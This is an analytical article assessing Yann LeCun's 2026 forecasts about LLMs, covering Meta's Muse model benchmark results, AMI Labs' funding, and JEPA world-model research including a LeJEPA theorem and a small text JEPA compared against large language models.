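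It's also unclear how much loading a dishwasher has to do with superintelligence, since a system could far exceed people at intellectual work without ever doing physical chores. LeCun would disagree, because he regards predicting the physical world as the basis of intelligence. His forecast looks much stronger under his definition of intelligence than under the usual one.

### Are these systems still LLMs?

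GPT-6.2 Astra takes in images, writes and runs code, and saves notes for later. LeCun could say that such a system is no longer an LLM. That would be consistent with the July 2025 talk, in which he said that "something will get there", but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore".

His remarks on particular techniques show more precisely where he draws the line:

| What the system does | How LeCun treats it |
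|---|---|
| Predicts one token after another | A pure LLM |
| Writes out its reasoning before answering | Still an LLM, working inefficiently |
| Writes many answers and has a second network choose | "No longer pure", but only "a very primitive form" of search |
| Cuts images or video into tokens and predicts them | The LLM approach applied to the world, which he thinks works badly |
| Plans by predicting results in an abstract representation | The alternative he wants to build |

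By this standard, an LLM trained with reinforcement learning or given a camera or a code editor is still an LLM, because it still works by producing tokens. Isola also uses the term broadly, to include agents such as Claude that grew out of language models and now handle other kinds of data. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 LeCun dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, and said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on it. That industry sells models that are trained with reinforcement learning, handle images and use tools, so LeCun seems to be using the term broadly too.

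A harder case would be an LLM that had learned internally to predict the results of actions in an abstract form. It would be built as an LLM but behave as a world model. LeCun would then have been right that intelligence needs a world model, but wrong about how to build one.

LeCun's conclusion didn't change during 2026. In Seoul, a month after Astra's release, he said that the next breakthrough would come from world models, not LLMs, though he granted that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics.

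In May 2026, LeCun also reportedly gave LLMs five years. Without his exact words, it is unclear whether he meant five years until people stop using them, until something better appears, or something else. His recorded five-year estimates concern human-level AI by any method and don't set a date by which LLMs must fail. In July 2025 he said five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to human-level AI. At Brown in April 2026 he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on such a path, but that it would probably take longer.

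## What has become of Meta's effort and LeCun's company?

Meta returned to the leading group of AI developers in 2026 with a family of language models called Muse, though the newest Muse models trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars. He and his collaborators have published a mathematical proof, software for testing world models and a small text model, but nothing that clearly counts as the "baby" system he forecast.

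### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was Meta's first model to reason step by step before answering. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes it as competitive but not dominant, based on Meta's own figures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, it scored 89.5%, against 92.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark beat all three on a hard health benchmark. Meta admitted that it was behind on coding and on long tasks that a model does on its own.

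After the Llama 4 affair, Kahn wanted independent experts to confirm these figures. Anyone could download Llama 4, but Meta did not release Muse Spark's parameters, so outsiders had less to examine. Meta was also abandoning the policy of open release that LeCun had pushed for with Llama 2.

Meta's new models eventually did well in independent tests. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months, 62 points on its Intelligence Index. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Zuckerberg had told staff in June 2025 that Meta's new models would reach the frontier "in the next year or so", and third place after fourteen months comes close to that. But only Meta's partners could use the version that received that score.

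Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. The launch post, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), claims "state-of-the-art performance" for both on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Reports of how they rank seem to contradict each other, because they mix up two models and several versions of Artificial Analysis' index:

| Model | Score | Version of the index | Position |
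|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Before 4 September | Third |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Mid-October | 2 points behind the leader |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | Version 5, from 27 October | 14 points behind the leader |
| Muse Ember, a cheap model | 36 | Version 5 | 22 points behind the leader |

Artificial Analysis (2026) made the index harder on 4 September, dropping GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it, and changed the tests again in October. A model's distance from the leader is therefore more informative than its score.

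The favourable ranking comes from *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). In mid-October, Muse Wonder Full was level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 points and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Two weeks later, version 5 of the index placed GPT-6 Astra above Muse Wonder Full, with 57 points, one behind Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored 50 at most. It still led one of the nine tests, on reading long PDF documents, but that test makes up only 5% of the index.

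For the first time, most of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. Tuning a model to public benchmarks would cause this kind of drop. But Artificial Analysis had also added harder science and coding tasks, and Muse Wonder Full may simply be weaker at those.

The ordinary Muse Wonder, which any developer can pay to use, looks worse. It costs $6.95 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra scores 13 points higher and costs $6.24. Meta does much better among cheap models. Muse Ember costs 14 cents per task, about a third as much as the Anthropic model with the same score.

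Meta seems to have expected doubts about its benchmarks. In the launch post, it compares tasks it targeted in training with tasks it didn't, and finds that Muse Wonder Full does better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict, which it attributes to a larger underlying model. If that holds up, it weakens LeCun's complaint that LLMs fail on unfamiliar questions. However, Meta chose which tasks to count as unfamiliar, so someone outside the company needs to check the finding.

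### Have people left, as LeCun forecast?

There is not enough evidence here to judge LeCun's forecast that many more people would leave Meta. Judging it would require a list of people who resigned after 2 January 2026, excluding those Meta laid off, and a rough estimate of how many would have left anyway while rivals were hiring. Kahn's account of Meta's reorganisations up to April names nobody who had left, but people may have left without being mentioned.

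There is a little evidence about Meta's AI leaders. Wang was still running the laboratory in May, when he gave a podcast his first interview about Muse Spark. The description of the episode, Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), also places Nat Friedman and Shengjia Zhao in Meta's AI hierarchy. The hosts wrote that Wang "tried his best to convince us that Meta can catch up to its rivals". So the leaders Zuckerberg had hired the previous summer had not left by then. But LeCun seems to have meant the people who had worked on Llama, and none of these three had.

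In March 2026, Meta created a separate organisation for applied AI engineering under Maher Saba, a vice president who reports to the chief technology officer, so Wang did not end up in charge of all of Meta's AI work. Kahn writes that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. This suggests that others shared LeCun's doubts about relying on one new laboratory for the whole effort, but Wang's laboratory still produced Muse Wonder seven months later.

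### A billion dollars and about a dozen people

AMI Labs announced its $1.03 billion in funding on 9 March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. In early June it had no product and roughly a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company planned offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore.

The company has no product yet, but three months is too soon to expect one from a research company. The papers LeCun and his collaborators published in 2026 are better evidence of progress, though following them requires some understanding of how JEPA works.

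### How JEPA learns and plans

Take a photograph of a dog on a beach and hide the part with the dog's legs. JEPA learns from it in four steps:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its encoding.
2. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the encoding of the hidden part.
3. The encoder also encodes the hidden part itself, which is available during training.
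4. Training compares the two encodings and adjusts the networks to bring them closer.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

*error = |predicted encoding − actual encoding|²*

The model never has to draw the legs, and the encoder can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact pattern of wet sand.

But the encoder could also leave out everything. If it gives every image the encoding (0, 0), the predictor is always right, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Some methods prevent it by pushing the encodings of different images apart. LeJEPA, a version that Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, requires the encodings of many images to spread out in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction. Identical encodings have no spread, so they are penalized heavily.

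Researchers have applied the same idea to video and language. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes related work that includes LLM-JEPA, a hybrid that trains a language model to predict both the next token and an encoding. A developer can evidently use both approaches in one model, although LeCun presents them as rivals.

For planning, the predictor also takes an action as input, like any world model. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that encodes a picture of the goal and measures how close each sequence of actions would come to it. If the goal's encoding is (3, 1), a series of pushes with a predicted encoding of (1, 1) ends 2 units away, while one with (3, 0.5) ends half a unit away, so the planner ranks the second higher. It can then try variations on the best sequences, carry out the first few actions, observe the result and plan again.

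This works only if situations with similar encodings are also similar in the real world. If the encoding mixes the position of a block with the colour of the table, the planner may choose a sequence whose final encoding closely matches the goal even though the block is in the wrong place.

### A proof that depends on a bell curve

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved in May that LeJEPA avoids this problem under certain conditions. They imagine a world with a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which a camera turns into a complicated image. Between one view and the next, each variable changes slightly:

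*next value = ρ × current value + noise*

Here *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how similar the two views are. If the variables follow independent bell curves, the best possible encoding is the hidden variables themselves, possibly rotated or reflected.

This is because LeJEPA rewards encodings that stay similar from one view to the next. If a variable has a correlation of *ρ* = 0.9 between views, a quadratic distortion of it has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.9³, or 0.73. Any distortion therefore makes the encoding less stable, and training removes it. A rotation does no harm because it preserves distances, so a planner that relies on distances will choose the same actions as it would with the true variables.

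They also proved that, within the class of worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only for the bell curve. That is a serious restriction, because a light switch that is either on or off doesn't follow a bell curve, and neither does a robot's joint that stops at its limit.

Klindt and colleagues tested this by training encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the poses came from a bell curve, the encoding matched the true joint angles with a score of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the poses came from a controller moving the arm to do a task, the overall score never exceeded 0.5, and plans made with the encoder were worse. The second case is closer to ordinary use, because working robots move to complete tasks. The researchers suggest collecting data from something closer to random movement, which is easy in a simulator but less desirable with a real robot in a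 kitchen.

The result on photographs was more encouraging. The LeJEPA encoder revealed nine labelled properties of the images better than several other encoders did, including two trained on far more data.

The theorem covers how a model represents the present, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn what an action does, which is the other part of a world model.

Maes and colleagues' software is meant to test that half. They warn that standard tests often look too much like the training data, so a model can succeed by exploiting coincidences without learning how objects behave. Their software checks for this by changing the colours, shapes, lighting and physical properties of simulated worlds. In August, *Flow-JEPA* (2026) found that irrelevant visual changes could badly disrupt planning in a representative JEPA world model, even though the objects still moved in the same way.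 A different kind of predictor reduced the damage in four simulated environments, so the weakness may be fixable.

### A small text model against large ones

Another paper by LeCun and Balestriero, published on 29 October, drew more attention. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) quotes an AI influencer who declared LeCun had been right.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied whether models trained separately on text and on images come to organise the world in the same way. Their model, with just 109 million parameters, learned from different descriptions of the same picture without seeing the picture itself. One description might mention a dog running on a beach and another a puppy playing by the sea. The model had to encode both similarly, which encouraged it to keep information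 about the scene and discard the wording.

They then took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model called DINOv2 and the ten most similar captions according to a text model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists:

| Text model | Parameters | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15.4% |
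| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15.1% |
| Next-token model trained on the same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Chance | – | 1% |

The JEPA outperformed a model about 660 times its size. It also reached about 11% with 42 times fewer training samples than the next-token model, but only 14 times fewer tokens, because each of its samples contained three texts. The comparison between the two small models is the most convincing part, because they had the same size, the same texts and the same number of samples in the full run, and differed only in training method.

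The comparison with the large models is less reliable. For each picture, two of the three texts came from an AI captioner that had seen it, so the text model benefited indirectly from vision. In a test without the captioner's texts, the overlap was 6.0% instead of 10.7%. The captioner was built on Llama 3, so LeCun's alternative to LLMs learned partly from sentences an LLM had written. One additional training run, with a different setting, reached 12.1%, below both large models.

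Even in the best result, the two models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Agreeing with an image model is also only one thing a text model might be good for. Qwen and Llama can answer questions and write code, while this JEPA only produces encodings. To caption photographs, Balestriero and LeCun had to attach a language model. The paper is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make text and image models agree, but it is no evidence that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

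### Does any of this count as a "baby" version?

A "baby" version would have to come from AMI Labs and plan actions. Balestriero and LeCun both list AMI Labs as an affiliation in the October paper, but the model takes no actions, and they state that their analysis does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions.

LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun and four colleagues published in March 2026, comes closer because it plans actions from images in simulated environments. But the same five people also worked on Maes and colleagues' software, and the paper on that software lists LeCun under New York University and does not mention AMI Labs. LeWorldModel therefore looks like academic research that the company could use rather than a system it has built.

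AMI Labs could probably technically fulfil the forecast by releasing something like LeWorldModel under its own name. That would be a small achievement for a company with a billion dollars, since V-JEPA 2 could already predict and plan in 2025, when LeCun was at Meta. A model that kept working when the lighting or the colour of the table changed would be much better evidence that his approach is advancing.

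LeCun forecast that "baby" versions would be ready within a year. In early December 2026, with about four weeks to go, no published evidence showed that they were. AMI Labs may have one that it hasn't shown publicly, which would still meet the forecast.
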